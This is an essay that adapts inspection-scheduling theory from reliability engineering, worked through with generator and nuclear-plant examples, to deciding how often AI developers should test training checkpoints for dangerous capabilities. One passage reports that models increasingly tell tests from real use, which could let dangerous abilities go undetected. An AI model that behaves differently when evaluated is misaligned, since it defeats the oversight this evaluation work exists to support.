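# Optimal Inspection Scheduling from Reliability Engineering, Applied to AI Capability Evaluation

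## Hidden failures in machines and undetected abilities in AI models

In reliability engineering, inspection scheduling means deciding how often to check equipment whose failures are found only by checking. Engineers have built mathematical models of the problem since the early 1960s, and standby equipment is a typical case. *Optimum Inspection Policies for a Standby Unit* (Nakagawa, 1980) uses the example of a hospital's backup generator, which can break down while idle without anyone noticing until someone checks it or the power fails. Such a breakdown is called a hidden failure, and a check for one is called an inspection. Inspecting more often takes more money and staff time but shortens the period in which the hospital unknowingly relies on a broken generator.

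An AI model in training poses a similar problem. Training changes what the model can do, and its developer learns of the change mainly by testing. Suppose a developer tests a model for the ability to help a novice build a biological weapon and finds nothing, then tests again six weeks later and finds the ability. The model gained it at some point between the tests, and from then until the second test, staff may have used, stored and copied the model under precautions meant for a weaker one. A threshold crossing is the moment a model first has an ability that its developer has defined as dangerous. It is the counterpart of a hidden failure, and in both cases the detection delay is the time between the event and its discovery.

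### A cracked fuel pipe

US rules require nuclear power plants to have an on-site source of electricity as well as the grid, and most plants rely on emergency diesel generators. The 94 operating plants have 234 of these generators, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Use of Operating Experience* (2025).

On November 2, 2022, operators at the Virgil C. Summer plant in South Carolina saw a small fuel leak during a 24-hour test of one of these generators. The leak grew, and they stopped the engine about six hours into the test. A crack had spread 140 degrees around a fuel pipe. According to the NRC's *Virgil C. Summer Nuclear Station* inspection report of October 2023, the generator would probably not have lasted the 24 hours required in an emergency. Nobody knew when the damage began. The plant had run the generator five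 times between June and early October, for one to three hours each time, without detecting the leak. The analysts assumed that vibration worsened the crack only while the engine ran, so they counted back through the log until they had 24 hours of operation. That gave an exposure period of 162 days, starting on May 24.

An earlier hidden failure at the same plant was easier to date. A valve in the emergency feedwater system was closed for 48 days in August and September 2000, and the system was out of action throughout, according to the NRC's *Final Significance Determination for a White Finding and Notice of Violation*. Failures of standby equipment are not rare. The Idaho National Engineering Laboratory (INEL) used older records from one group of US plants to estimate a generator's unreliability at 0.044, or about one failure in 23 demands. The estimate was based on 50 failures in 181 unplanned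 demands and 682 tests.

### Training and testing a frontier model

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple computing units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights or parameters. Training feeds the network examples and adjusts the weights to reduce its errors, and each update is called a step. Frontier models, the most capable of their time, are trained in several stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge and varied body of text. Post-training then adapts it to particular uses with much less data. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines midtraining as an intermediate phase that adds specialized material such as code and mathematics and is shorter than pretraining but longer than fine-tuning.

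*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) describes the full training sequence of the open Olmo 3 models, which have 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. The developers pretrained and midtrained a base model, then extended the length of text it could handle. In post-training, they trained it on worked examples, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a program scores them, and the updates make high-scoring answers more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that gains since January 2025 had come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation during use, while earlier gains came largely from bigger models and longer initial training. An evaluation schedule that stopped at the end of pretraining would therefore miss much of the period in which new abilities now appear.

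Training software periodically saves a copy of the model's parameters, called a checkpoint. Each checkpoint is a working model, so developers can test it while training continues. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) tests checkpoints from steps 10, 15 and 20 of a short reinforcement learning stage. The baseline model scored 61.2% on a set of software repair tasks before the stage, then 60.4%, 61.4% and 60.4% at those steps. Some developers also publish their checkpoints. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes an open model with published checkpoints for every major stage from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

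A capability evaluation is a set of tests of what a model can do. It needs tasks, a set-up that gives the model instructions and often software tools, and a scoring rule. If the ability is dangerous, it also needs a performance threshold at which the developer will act. The turnaround time is the time from taking a checkpoint to having the results. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives examples of dangerous abilities, including enabling a non-expert to make biological or chemical weapons, causing catastrophic harm by cyberattack, and evading human control. It warns that such abilities can arise unpredictably and escape notice.

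They also proposed that the assessed risk should determine whether the model is released without restrictions, released with safeguards, or not released. A developer that finds during training that a model has crossed a threshold can also pause the run, guard the weights more closely, or limit use by its own staff. Often the finding is less definite. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models might help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. Twelve companies published or updated frameworks that year describing how they would manage such risks.

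### Lifetime distribution and hazard rate

Maintenance planners learned early that an overall failure rate is a poor guide to when to act. The US Department of the Army's *Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (2003) traces its method to the airlines and to a 1978 United Airlines study for the Department of Defense, which put new emphasis on detecting hidden failures. Planners using the method consider how likely an item is to fail at each age, given that it has lasted that long.

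The handbook NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the standard definitions. The lifetime distribution F(t) is the probability that a unit fails by age t. Its slope is the density f(t), the probability of failure per unit of time at age t as seen from the start of the unit's life. The survival function S(t) = 1 − F(t) is the probability that the unit lasts beyond t. The hazard rate is

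h(t) = f(t) / (1 − F(t)),

the chance per unit of time that the failure happens now, given that it has not happened yet.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 identical generators fail in their first year and 18 more fail in the thirteenth month. At the start of that month, F is 0.10 and 900 machines still work. The density over the month is 18/1,000, or 0.018 per month, and the hazard rate is 18/900, or 0.020 per month. An owner whose generator has survived its first year should use the hazard rate, because it excludes the 100 machines that have already failed. Likewise, a developer whose model has just passed an accurate evaluation needs the chance of a crossing from now on, given none so far.

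The cumulative hazard H(t) is the hazard added up from age 0 to t, and F(t) = 1 − e^(−H(t)). When the hazard is constant, engineers write it as λ, and H(t) = λt. A unit with constant hazard does not age, so at λ = 0.02 per month, a working five-year-old machine is as likely to fail next month as a new one. The three units compared below each have a 30% chance of failing within 90 days. Their cumulative hazard is H(t) = 0.357 × (t/90)^k, where t is in days and the exponent k sets the shape of the hazard. Each percentage is the chance that a unit still working at the start of a period fails during that period.

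| Hazard | First 30 days | Second 30 days | Third 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling (k = 0.5) | 18.6% | 8.2% | 6.3% |
| Constant (k = 1) | 11.2% | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| Rising (k = 2) | 3.9% | 11.2% | 18.0% |

An inspector with only a few visits would space them evenly for the constant hazard, schedule more of them early for the falling hazard, and more of them late for the rising hazard. A sequential schedule follows the hazard in this way, with inspection times that are fixed in advance and unequally spaced.

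According to NIST, the hazard of most products takes all three shapes in turn. It starts high because of manufacturing defects and falls quickly for some weeks or months, then stays flat for a long period, and finally rises as the product wears out. Engineers call the graph of this pattern the bathtub curve. In the handbook's example of a rising hazard, about 30% of a company's automotive fuel pumps fail within five years at 800 hours of use a year. The calculated hazard rises from about 0.6 failures per 10,000 hours at the end of the first year to about 1.3 at the end of the fifth.

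The bathtub curve describes how a machine's failure rate changes with age, but nobody has an equivalent for training runs. The hazard of crossing a capability threshold might rise as abilities build on one another, or it might jump when the developer starts a new stage with new data and then fall back. These two patterns call for quite different evaluation schedules.

### How the two problems correspond

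| Standby equipment | Model in training |
|---|---|
| Hidden failure | Threshold crossing |
| Inspection, such as a test run | Capability evaluation of a checkpoint |
| Age, in days or running hours | Training progress, in days, tokens, computation or loss |
| F(t): chance of failure by age t | F(t): chance of a crossing by point t in training |
| Detection delay: from failure to the inspection that reveals it | Detection delay: from crossing to the evaluation result that reveals it |
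| Inspection cost, c1: labor, fuel, wear | Evaluation cost, c1: computation, staff, outside experts, any interruption of training |
| Delay cost, c2: expected loss per unit of time without working backup | Delay cost, c2: expected loss per unit of time in which people handle the model as if it were less capable |
| Repair or replacement | Safeguards, tighter security, a pause or no release |

The last row is the weakest comparison. A repaired generator starts a new lifetime and can fail again, so much of the theory deals with endless cycles of failure and repair. Safeguards around a model usually leave the ability in place, so a training run normally crosses any given threshold only once. The theory of a single lifetime therefore fits a training run better than the theory of repeated lifetimes.

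The developer also has an advantage over the plant operator in working out when the change happened. The analysts at V.C. Summer had to infer the start of the exposure from a log of running hours, but a developer who has kept checkpoints can evaluate older ones to find the two consecutive checkpoints between which the model crossed the threshold. The developer can then calculate how long detection was delayed and use that data to help estimate the hazard in the next run.

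### The choice of clock

The 162 days of exposure at V.C. Summer contained only 24 hours of running, including three that the analysts assumed the engine could still have managed. The 28 days up to July 12 added one hour of running, and the next 35 days added three. The tests were roughly monthly, but the running time between them, which determined the wear on the pipe, was very uneven.

Time between evaluations in training can also be measured in calendar days, tokens or computation. Calendar days are best for measuring the harm from late detection, since thieves and careless users have more opportunities the longer a model's crossing of a capability threshold goes unnoticed. Tokens and computation track more closely how much training has changed the model. Effective compute refines the computation measure by adjusting for improvements in algorithms. The conversion between these units depends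 on the model. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives training speeds of 7,700 tokens per second on each graphics processor for the 7-billion-parameter model and 1,960 for the larger one. With 1,000 processors at those speeds, evaluating every 100 billion tokens would mean a test every 3.6 hours for the small model and every 14.2 hours for the large one.

Counting training steps does not remove the difficulty, because models can process different amounts of data per step. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) lists Olmo 3 checkpoints in which the large model reaches 500 billion tokens at step 60,000 and the small one at step 119,000. The listed checkpoints are at about 8.4 billion, 50 billion, 500 billion, 2 trillion and 4 trillion tokens. The last gap is nearly 50 times as long as the first in tokens, but the data only doubled over the last gap and grew sixfold over the first. Spacing evaluations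 by equal drops in loss, the model's average prediction error, would cluster them early in pretraining, because loss tends to fall fast at first and slowly later.

Days and steps are not equivalent units across training stages. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* found that producing answers takes up most of the time and energy in reinforcement learning. A day of reinforcement learning is therefore not equivalent to a day of pretraining. Steps differ even more. Evaluating once every 1,000 steps would mean 656 evaluations in the first pretraining stage of the large Olmo model and none in the 20-step stage of *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*.

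The hazard rate also depends on whether time is measured in days or tokens. The hazard per day equals the hazard per token times the number of tokens processed per day. If a developer doubles the number of processors halfway through a run and speed also doubles, a hazard that is constant per token doubles per day. Evaluations at fixed calendar intervals would then be too sparse in the second half or needlessly dense in the first.

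### Assumptions behind an inspection schedule

Nakagawa listed the conditions of his model, including a given lifetime distribution, fixed costs and a check that takes negligible time. Applying such a model to AI training requires six assumptions.

- The hazard is known, at least roughly. Knowledge of it comes from failures, and NIST points out that a test in which 5 of 10 units fail is more informative than one with 2 failures among 1,000. Generators have decades of records behind them. Crossings are few, and each new frontier model differs from the last.

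- Failure has a clear moment. NIST leaves it to the engineer and the customer to define what counts as one, and the definition can decide the case. The NRC first rated the V.C. Summer finding as "yellow," of substantial safety significance. The operator then presented an analysis showing that the generator could have run for six hours in an emergency, and the NRC (2023) settled on "white," low to moderate. A model that completes a dangerous task in one attempt out of five raises the same difficulty.

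- Tests are accurate. The chance that one inspection fails to reveal a failure that is present is the miss probability, β, and the simplest models set it to zero. The short generator runs suggest how optimistic that can be. AI tests also have noise of their own: in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, a drop from 46.1% to 39.3% on a set of 89 tasks came down to six tasks. More worrying, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, which could let dangerous abilities go undetected.

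- The loss grows with the delay. Many models charge the same amount for every day that a failure stays hidden. Nakagawa instead charged a single sum if the generator was dead when the power failed, so that a longer delay raised the chance of paying it. An undetected ability could fit either pattern, or do most of its harm on the first day.

- The test leaves the system as it was. Nakagawa first assumed that each inspection made the generator as good as new, called this implausible in practice, and worked out a second version in which inspection had no effect on the failure rate. Real maintenance can do damage, as the Department of the Army manual warns, and on the NRC's assumption every test run at V.C. Summer lengthened the crack. Running tests on a copy does not alter the model in training. Developers who adjust the training in response to the results do alter it.

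- A finding leads to a useful response. At V.C. Summer mechanics replaced the cracked pipe and the plant repeated the 24-hour test. A developer needs safeguards that are ready and that work, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that users can still sometimes get harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps. If the developer would carry on exactly as before whatever the evaluation found, finding the crossing sooner is worth nothing, and the best interval between evaluations is infinite.

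## Theory: when to inspect if every inspection is accurate and instant

Barlow, Hunter and Proschan published the standard model of inspection scheduling in *Optimum Checking Procedures* (1963). A unit starts working at time 0 and fails at an unknown time, but its owner knows the lifetime distribution F(t). Inspections take no time, never miss a failure and have no effect on the unit. The problem ends when an inspection finds the failure, so the model covers a single lifetime, which fits a training run.

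Each inspection costs c1, and each unit of time between the failure and its discovery costs c2. Suppose the inspections take place at times t₁, t₂, t₃ and so on, with t₀ = 0, and the unit fails at time t, between tₖ and tₖ₊₁. The owner has already paid for k inspections that found nothing. One more reveals the failure, after a delay of tₖ₊₁ − t. The total is c1(k + 1) + c2(tₖ₊₁ − t), and averaging over all possible failure times gives the expected cost:

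C = Σ ∫ [c1(k + 1) + c2(tₖ₊₁ − t)] dF(t),

where each integral runs from tₖ to tₖ₊₁ and the sum covers k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. *Inspection Policies*, a chapter of the textbook *Maintenance Theory of Reliability*, rewrites the sum in a form that is easier to use:

C = Σ [c1 + c2(tₖ₊₁ − tₖ)] S(tₖ) − c2μ,

where S(t) is the survival function and μ is the mean lifetime. The inspection at tₖ₊₁ takes place only if the unit was still working at tₖ, which has probability S(tₖ). Adding up the gaps, each multiplied by that probability, gives the expected time until detection. Subtracting the mean lifetime leaves the expected delay.

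### The optimality condition

The best schedule is one that the owner cannot improve by moving any single inspection. Suppose the owner postpones the inspection at tₖ by an hour. Any failure since the previous inspection then stays hidden for an extra hour, at an expected cost of c2[F(tₖ) − F(tₖ₋₁)]. On the other hand, if the unit fails during that extra hour, which has a probability of about f(tₖ), this inspection now reveals the failure and the owner does not have to wait for the next one. That saves the price of an inspection and almost a whole gap of delay, or c1 + c2(tₖ₊₁ − tₖ). At the best schedule the loss and the saving are equal:

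c2[F(tₖ) − F(tₖ₋₁)] = f(tₖ)[c1 + c2(tₖ₊₁ − tₖ)].

Rearranging gives the length of the next gap:

tₖ₊₁ − tₖ = [F(tₖ) − F(tₖ₋₁)]/f(tₖ) − c1/c2.

Once the owner has chosen t₁, this formula gives t₂, then t₃, and so on. Barlow, Hunter and Proschan found t₁ itself by trial and error, starting from the value at which the expected cost of delay before the first inspection, c2 times the integral of F from 0 to t₁, equals c1. They had also proved that the gaps in the best schedule get shorter over time, provided that the ratio f(t + Δ)/f(t) falls as t grows. A gap longer than the one before it therefore means that t₁ was too late, and a negative gap means that it was too early. The owner adjusts t₁ and repeats the calculation.

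Kaio and Osaki (1988), in *Inspection policies*, applied this procedure to a unit with a mean lifetime of 200 time units, an inspection cost of 20 and a delay cost of 1 per time unit. The lifetime follows a gamma distribution whose hazard rises from zero and levels off at 0.01. The starting rule puts the first inspection at 130.2, and the formula then gives gaps of 85.5, 84.7 and 91.8. The gaps should not lengthen, but the third is longer than the second, so 130.2 is too late for the first inspection.

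The best time for the first inspection is about 122.9, but tiny changes to it have large effects later. Kaio and Osaki compared schedules starting at 122.889 and 122.941. The two schedules were 0.1 apart at the second inspection, 0.6 apart at the fifth and 8.3 apart at the tenth. The fourteenth inspection came at 898.0 in one and 962.5 in the other.

The cause is easiest to see with a constant hazard λ. If the last gap was g, the next is (e^(λg) − 1)/λ − c1/c2, so a small error in one gap is e^(λg) times as large in the next. This factor is always above 1, so the error grows at each step. In Kaio and Osaki's example, the difference between the schedules grew by about 70% at most steps.

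The instability barely affected the expected cost, which was 95.1 for one schedule and 95.2 for the other, because the unit had less than a 1% chance of lasting until the tenth inspection. It was a nuisance when computers were slow, but *Inspection and Replacement Models for Reliability and Maintenance* (Chipoyera, 2017) found that modern computers easily calculate the best schedule for a fixed period when the lifetime distribution is known.

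### Constant hazard and the square-root rule

A unit with a constant hazard does not age, so every gap should have the same length, T. With F(t) = 1 − e^(−λt), the fraction in the optimality condition reduces to (e^(λT) − 1)/λ, and the condition becomes

e^(λT) − 1 − λT = λc1/c2.

A computer can solve this for T, but there is a good approximation. If a failure within any one gap is unlikely, λT is small and e^(λT) is close to 1 + λT + (λT)²/2. The left side is then about (λT)²/2, which gives the square-root rule:

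T = √(2c1/(λc2)).

A more direct argument leads to the same rule. Inspecting every T months costs c1/T a month. Failures occur at a rate of λ a month and stay hidden for T/2 months on average, so the expected cost of delay is λc2T/2 a month. A longer interval lowers the inspection cost and raises the delay cost, and their sum is lowest when the two are equal.

Suppose a hospital generator has a hazard of 0.02 per month, an inspection costs $400, and a month without working backup costs an expected $10,000. The rule gives an interval of √(800/200), or two months, and the exact equation gives 1.99 months. With a two-month interval, the hospital spends $200 a month on inspections and loses an expected $200 a month to delay in detecting failures. A manager can use this equality to check an existing schedule, since inspections are too frequent if they cost much more than the expected loss from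 delay.

The approximation gets worse as the interval grows relative to the mean lifetime. For a hazard of 0.01 and c1/c2 ratios of 2, 5 and 10, *Inspection Policies* gives exact intervals of 19.4, 30.0 and 41.6, while the square-root rule gives 20.0, 31.6 and 44.7. Even the last, which is 7% too long, raises the expected cost by only 0.3%. The chapter also notes that the rule has the same form as a classical formula for how often a business should order stock. In that formula, c1 is the cost of placing an order, c2 the cost of holding stock and λ the rate of demand.

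Because of the square root, the interval changes much less than the estimates behind it. If the hospital put c2 at $1 million a month, a hundred times too high, it would inspect every 0.2 months, or about every six days, which is ten times too often. But it would still waste money, spending $2,000 a month on inspections to remove most of a $200 loss. Using r times the best interval multiplies the total cost by about (r + 1/r)/2. A twofold error in c2 adds 6% to the total, a tenfold error adds 74%, and a hundredfold error makes it five times as large. Errors in λ have the same effect. A developer that can estimate the cost of a late discovery only to within a factor of a hundred knows the best evaluation interval only to within a factor of ten.

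The rule also assumes that losses begin at the moment of failure. *Inspection Policies* describes a different cost model, which Munford proposed in 1981 for continuous production. This model starts counting losses at the last successful inspection, as if a factory had to discard everything it had made since then. The average loss per failure is then c2T, twice as much as before, and the best interval is about 29% shorter, at √(c1/(λc2)). A developer would be in this position if it had to review every use of a model since the model's last clean evaluation.

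### A cap on undetected failure

Some owners would rather limit the risk directly than estimate the cost of delay. With a constant hazard, the chance that a unit has failed rises from zero just after an inspection to about λT just before the next, so it averages about λT/2. Keeping that average at or below a limit ε requires an inspection at least once every 2ε/λ. For the hospital generator and a limit of 1%, the interval is one month, half as long as the one that minimized cost.

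Nakagawa set such a limit on the chance that the standby generator is dead when the grid fails. Grid failures occur at random at a rate α. If repairs take no time, the longest acceptable interval is the T that solves

∫ F(t) αe^(−αt) dt / (1 − e^(−αT)) = ε,

with the integral running from 0 to T. The left side is an average of F over the gap that gives slightly more weight to its early part. When grid failures are rare compared with inspections, the weights are almost equal and the average is close to λT/2.

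Nakagawa also calculated the intervals that minimize cost. In one example, a generator has a mean lifetime of 2,000 hours, a check costs $3, a repair costs $30 and the grid fails about six times a year. If each check leaves the generator as good as new, the best interval is 439 hours when a dead generator during a grid failure costs $150, and 330 hours when it costs $350. If that cost is low enough compared with the cost of a check and a repair, never inspecting is cheapest.

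A cap is more sensitive to the hazard than the square-root rule is. If the hazard quadruples, the cap cuts the interval to a quarter, whereas the square-root rule halves it. An owner who uses a cap doesn't have to specify a delay cost, but the cap still implies one. For the hospital generator, a 1% limit means inspecting every month, which would minimize cost if c2 were $40,000 a month, four times the figure assumed above.

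The US Federal Railroad Administration published procedures of this kind for finding the inspection period that keeps the share of failed units in service at or below a given percentage, with a chosen level of confidence.

### Inspecting more often as the hazard rises

A constant hazard is the easy case. For other hazards, Keller (1974), in *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure*, avoided the unstable chain of gaps by assuming that inspections are frequent enough to describe with a smooth density. The density n(t) is the number of inspections per unit of time around time t. The gap near t is then about 1/n(t), and a failure at t stays hidden for about half of that, or 1/(2n(t)). The expected cost becomes

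C = ∫ S(t) [c1n(t) + c2h(t)/(2n(t))] dt.

The bracket contains the spending on inspections and the expected loss from delay, per unit of time, for a unit that is still working at t. Keller minimized the total with the calculus of variations. In this case it is enough to minimize the bracket separately at each moment, since the choice of n at one time does not affect the bracket at any other. Setting its derivative, c1 − c2h(t)/(2n(t)²), to zero gives

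n(t) = √(c2h(t)/(2c1)).

The gap at time t is therefore about √(2c1/(c2h(t))), which is the square-root rule with the current hazard in place of λ. Gaps shrink as the hazard rises because an undetected failure becomes more likely in each hour of waiting, while the cost of an inspection stays the same. To set the dates, the owner integrates the density from time 0 and inspects each time the total reaches a whole number.

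The formula also applies when the hazard falls or jumps. If the hazard of a threshold crossing rose ninefold when a developer began a new training stage, evaluations should become three times as frequent from that point.

*Inspection Policies* compares Keller's formula with the best schedule for a hazard that rises in proportion to age. With a lifetime distribution of F(t) = 1 − e^(−(t/500)²) and a c1/c2 ratio of 10, the formula puts the first three inspections at 177.8, 282.3 and 369.9, while the best times are 205.6, 307.6 and 392.3. By the fourteenth inspection the two schedules differ by less than 1%. The formula is least accurate at the start, where the hazard is close to zero and inspections are too sparse for a smooth density to describe them well.

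### How much the approximations cost

Munford and Shahani (1972) also sought to avoid the trial and error. They gave every gap between inspections the same probability, p, that a unit working at the start of the gap fails before the end, so the owner has only one number to choose. This method gives the best schedule when the hazard is constant. When the hazard varies, the gap is roughly p/h(t), so a fourfold rise in the hazard cuts the gap to a quarter, while Keller's formula only halves it. With a rising hazard, Munford and Shahani's schedule therefore tends to start too late and place later inspections too close together.

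Nakagawa and Yasui (1980) kept the optimality condition but worked backwards. They picked a late inspection time, assumed that the gaps around it shrink by a small fixed amount, and calculated each earlier time from the later ones. This reduces the errors that grow in the forward calculation. Kaio and Osaki extended Keller's density, mainly to handle more complicated inspections. For accurate and instant inspections, their method leads to Keller's formula.

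Kaio and Osaki compared the methods on the gamma-distributed lifetime described earlier.

| Method | 1st inspection | 5th inspection | 10th inspection | Expected cost | Excess over best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow, Hunter and Proschan | 122.9 | 402.6 | 709.5 | 95.11 | – |
| Nakagawa and Yasui | 126.2 | 405.4 | 715.1 | 95.13 | 0.03% |
| Munford and Shahani | 130.7 | 395.6 | 676.0 | 95.39 | 0.3% |
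| Kaio and Osaki | 113.9 | 415.1 | 758.0 | 95.54 | 0.5% |

Kaio and Osaki concluded that the differences were insignificant and that owners should use whichever method was convenient. They recommended their own method, although it had the highest cost of the four, because it gives a unique answer immediately and works for any lifetime distribution. Both methods based on the optimality condition work only if f(t + Δ)/f(t) falls over time.

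This is one example with one set of costs, but the result fits what the square-root rule shows about errors, since total cost changes little near its minimum. For AI evaluation, where nobody knows the hazard to within 10%, choosing among these methods matters much less than estimating the hazard.

### A fixed end date

The schedules so far continue until an inspection finds the failure. A training run has a planned end, and *Inspection Policies* adapts the model to a unit that has to work for a fixed period, with the last inspection at the end. For a constant hazard, the owner calculates T as before, divides the period by T, rounds the result both down and up, and chooses the number of inspections with the lower cost. When λ is 0.01 and c1/c2 is 10, T is 41.6. A period of 100 should then have two inspections, at 50 and 100, and a period of 50 should have one, at the end.

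The chapter also works through an example in which the hazard rises in proportion to age. The period and the unit's mean lifetime are both 100, an inspection costs 2, and delay costs 1 per unit of time. The best plan has four inspections, at 44.1, 66.0, 84.0 and 100. The published totals include the expected working time, about 79.0, which is the same for every schedule. Without it, the expected cost is 12.2 for four inspections, 12.5 for either three or five, 14.8 for eight and 23.0 for a single inspection at the end. Keller's formula, scaled to fit the period, gives four inspections at 39.7, 63.0, 82.5 and 100, which also cost about 12.2.

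Four evenly spaced inspections would cost 13.3, which is 9% more than the best plan. Most of the benefit therefore comes from having about the right number of inspections, and placing them carefully saves a modest amount more. Chipoyera similarly concluded that evenly spaced inspections over a fixed period need not reduce profit much for the Weibull family of distributions, to which this example belongs.

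### When the lifetime distribution is unknown

Every method so far requires F, but there may be no basis for estimating it for a new kind of equipment or a new AI model. In 1961 Derman proposed a minimax schedule for this situation. *Minimax surveillance schedules with partial information* (Roeloffs, 1963) explains that this schedule minimizes the highest expected cost that any failure distribution could produce.

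The calculation needs something else in place of F, usually an end date. Without an end date, the worst-case cost has no limit, because a failure could come after the owner has paid for any number of inspections, and an owner who stopped inspecting might never discover it.

When the end date is fixed and inspections are accurate, a failure between tₖ and tₖ₊₁ costs the most if it happens just after tₖ, for a total of c1(k + 1) + c2(tₖ₊₁ − tₖ). If this worst-case cost is higher for one gap than for the others, the owner can lower the maximum by shortening that gap and lengthening the rest. The minimax schedule therefore has the same worst-case cost for every gap, so each gap is shorter than the one before by c1/c2.

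In the example with a period of 100, the minimax schedule has ten inspections, with gaps of 19, 17, 15 and so on down to 1. Its cost can never exceed 21, whereas the four-inspection plan could cost as much as 46 if the unit failed immediately. But if the hazard rises in proportion to age, the minimax schedule has an expected cost of 17.2, compared with 12.2 for the four-inspection plan, so not knowing the hazard adds about 40% to the expected cost.

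The gaps shrink because an owner who has already paid for many inspections reaches the same total cost after a shorter delay, not because any evidence suggests that late failures are more likely. A developer might reasonably reject that logic, since money already spent on evaluations does not make a dangerous ability more harmful.

Keller also derived a minimax schedule using the inspection density. *Inspection schedules when the lifetime distribution of a single-unit system is completely unknown* (Leung, 2001) extended that approach to inspections that take time or can give wrong results.

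Partial knowledge of F can also help. Roeloffs assumed that the owner knows one percentile, such as the age by which 10% of units fail, and found the minimax schedule for a unit that runs until a set end date or until an inspection finds a failure. *Minimax surveillance schedules for replaceable units* (Roeloffs, 1967) dropped the end date for units that the owner can replace at will. According to Chipoyera, Beichelt studied the case of a known mean lifetime in 1981. A developer starting a new training run has an end date but rarely a reliable percentile or mean.

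Some minimax schedules also set inspection times at random. *Minimax Policies for Unobservable Inspections* treats the problem as a game between an inspector and an opponent, with a fixed number of inspections in a fixed period. Random timing makes sense when the person under inspection wants to avoid detection. *Random inspection schedules with non-decreasing intensity* (Viscolani, 1992) gives the example of a taxpayer who would start paying just before an inspection if its date were predictable.

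When inspections occur completely at random at a constant average rate, the expected wait for the next one is the full average gap between inspections, compared with half the gap when they are evenly spaced. For the hospital generator, random inspections would raise the lowest possible total cost from $400 to about $566 a month. The hospital would gain nothing in return, because a generator cannot time its failures to avoid inspections.

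## Theory: inspections that miss failures, take time or change what they test

The hospital generator in the previous section has a hazard of 0.02 per month. An inspection costs $400, and a month without working backup costs an expected $10,000. With accurate, instant inspections, the best interval was two months and the total cost was $400 a month. Real inspections have several flaws, some of which make the best interval shorter and others longer.

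### Misses that vary from test to test

Suppose each inspection has a probability β of missing a failure, and that one miss makes the next neither more nor less likely. A failure happens on average half a gap before the next inspection. Each miss then keeps it hidden for one more gap. The average number of misses before discovery is β + β² + β³ + ..., which equals β/(1 − β), so the mean detection delay is

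T/2 + Tβ/(1 − β) = T(1 + β)/(2(1 − β)).

With this delay in place of T/2, the cost per month is lowest at

T = √(2c1/(λc2)) × √((1 − β)/(1 + β)).

| Miss probability | Mean delay | Best interval relative to an accurate test | Lowest total cost relative to an accurate test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5T | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.61T | 0.90 | 1.11 |
| 0.25 | 0.83T | 0.77 | 1.29 |
| 0.5 | 1.5T | 0.58 | 1.73 |
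| 0.9 | 9.5T | 0.23 | 4.36 |

If the hospital's inspections miss half of all failures, it should inspect every 1.15 months instead of every two, which would reduce the total cost from $800 to $693 a month. Kaio and Osaki's *Inspection Policies* extends Keller's inspection density to show that intervals should shorten by the same factor for any lifetime distribution.

The hospital could instead run the test twice at each visit, which cuts the probability of missing a failure to 25% but doubles the cost of testing per visit. At the best interval for that plan, the total is $730 a month, 5% more than for evenly spaced single tests, because a later test can also catch failures that happened after the previous one. A second run at the same visit is worthwhile only if it costs less than 80% as much as the first. This may often be true of AI evaluations, where building the tasks and setting up the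 tools can account for much of the cost.

A clean result from a fallible test does not guarantee that a unit works. After two months, the chance that a new generator has failed is 3.9%, and a clean result from a test that misses half of failures lowers it only to 2.0%. If the hospital keeps inspecting every two months and finding nothing, the chance of a hidden failure just after a clean result settles at about 4%. The wait before the first inspection should be the longest because only then is the unit certain to be working at the start. In an example from Kaio and Osaki with a hazard of 0.02 and a miss probability of 0.1, the first inspection comes after 15.1 time units and the rest follow every 13.4.

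*Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* (1996) solved the scheduling problem exactly for any failure distribution and for tests that both miss failures and take time. It used dynamic programming, which finds the best plan by working out the best continuation from each situation that could arise.

### Misses that repeat

A second test often misses a failure for the same reason the first one did, but the formula above treats their chances of finding it as independent. Repeating the short generator runs at V.C. Summer, however many times, could not have revealed a fault that took six hours to appear.

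Engineers who work on safety valves and shutdown systems describe this with proof test coverage, the share of hidden failures that a test is able to reveal. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, point out that a perfect test would need the same conditions as a real emergency. Failures outside the test's coverage may stay hidden until an emergency or a full overhaul. For coverage v, test interval T and overhaul interval T₀, the average probability that the unit is dead is about

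vλT/2 + (1 − v)λT₀/2.

The test interval appears only in the first term. In Rausand and Lundteigen's example, a system has one hidden failure per million hours, coverage is 80%, tests are annual and an overhaul takes place every ten years. The formula gives an average probability of 0.0123, of which 0.0088 comes from failures that the test cannot reveal. Monthly tests would lower the total only to 0.0091. Raising coverage to 90% while still testing once a year would lower it to 0.0083, which is more than monthly tests would.

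The best interval also moves in the opposite direction, getting longer, when an inspection can reveal only a share v of failures. The hazard of detectable failures is then vλ, so the square-root rule gives T = √(2c1/(vλc2)). The best interval for the hospital's test is 2.8 months if it can never detect half of all failures, but 1.15 months if it misses half of them at random. In both cases the test finds half of the failures on the first try, so an owner who knows only that figure cannot determine the best interval.

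Failures that the test can't reveal are also far more expensive. If the hospital overhauls the generator every two years, they stay hidden for a year on average and cost $1,200 a month, however often the hospital runs the test. A different test that could reveal them, costing $400 and carried out every 2.8 months, would reduce that to $283 a month, including the price of the test.

Partial tests deliberately check for only some failures. Closing a shutdown valve completely may stop the whole plant, so operators sometimes move it only 15% or 20% of the way, which is enough to show whether it is stuck. Valve Magazine (2017) put the typical effectiveness of even a full closing test at about 70%, or lower if the valve has to shut tightly. According to Rausand and Lundteigen, adding partial tests between full ones lets the operator either improve safety on the same full-test schedule or save money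 by running full tests less often.

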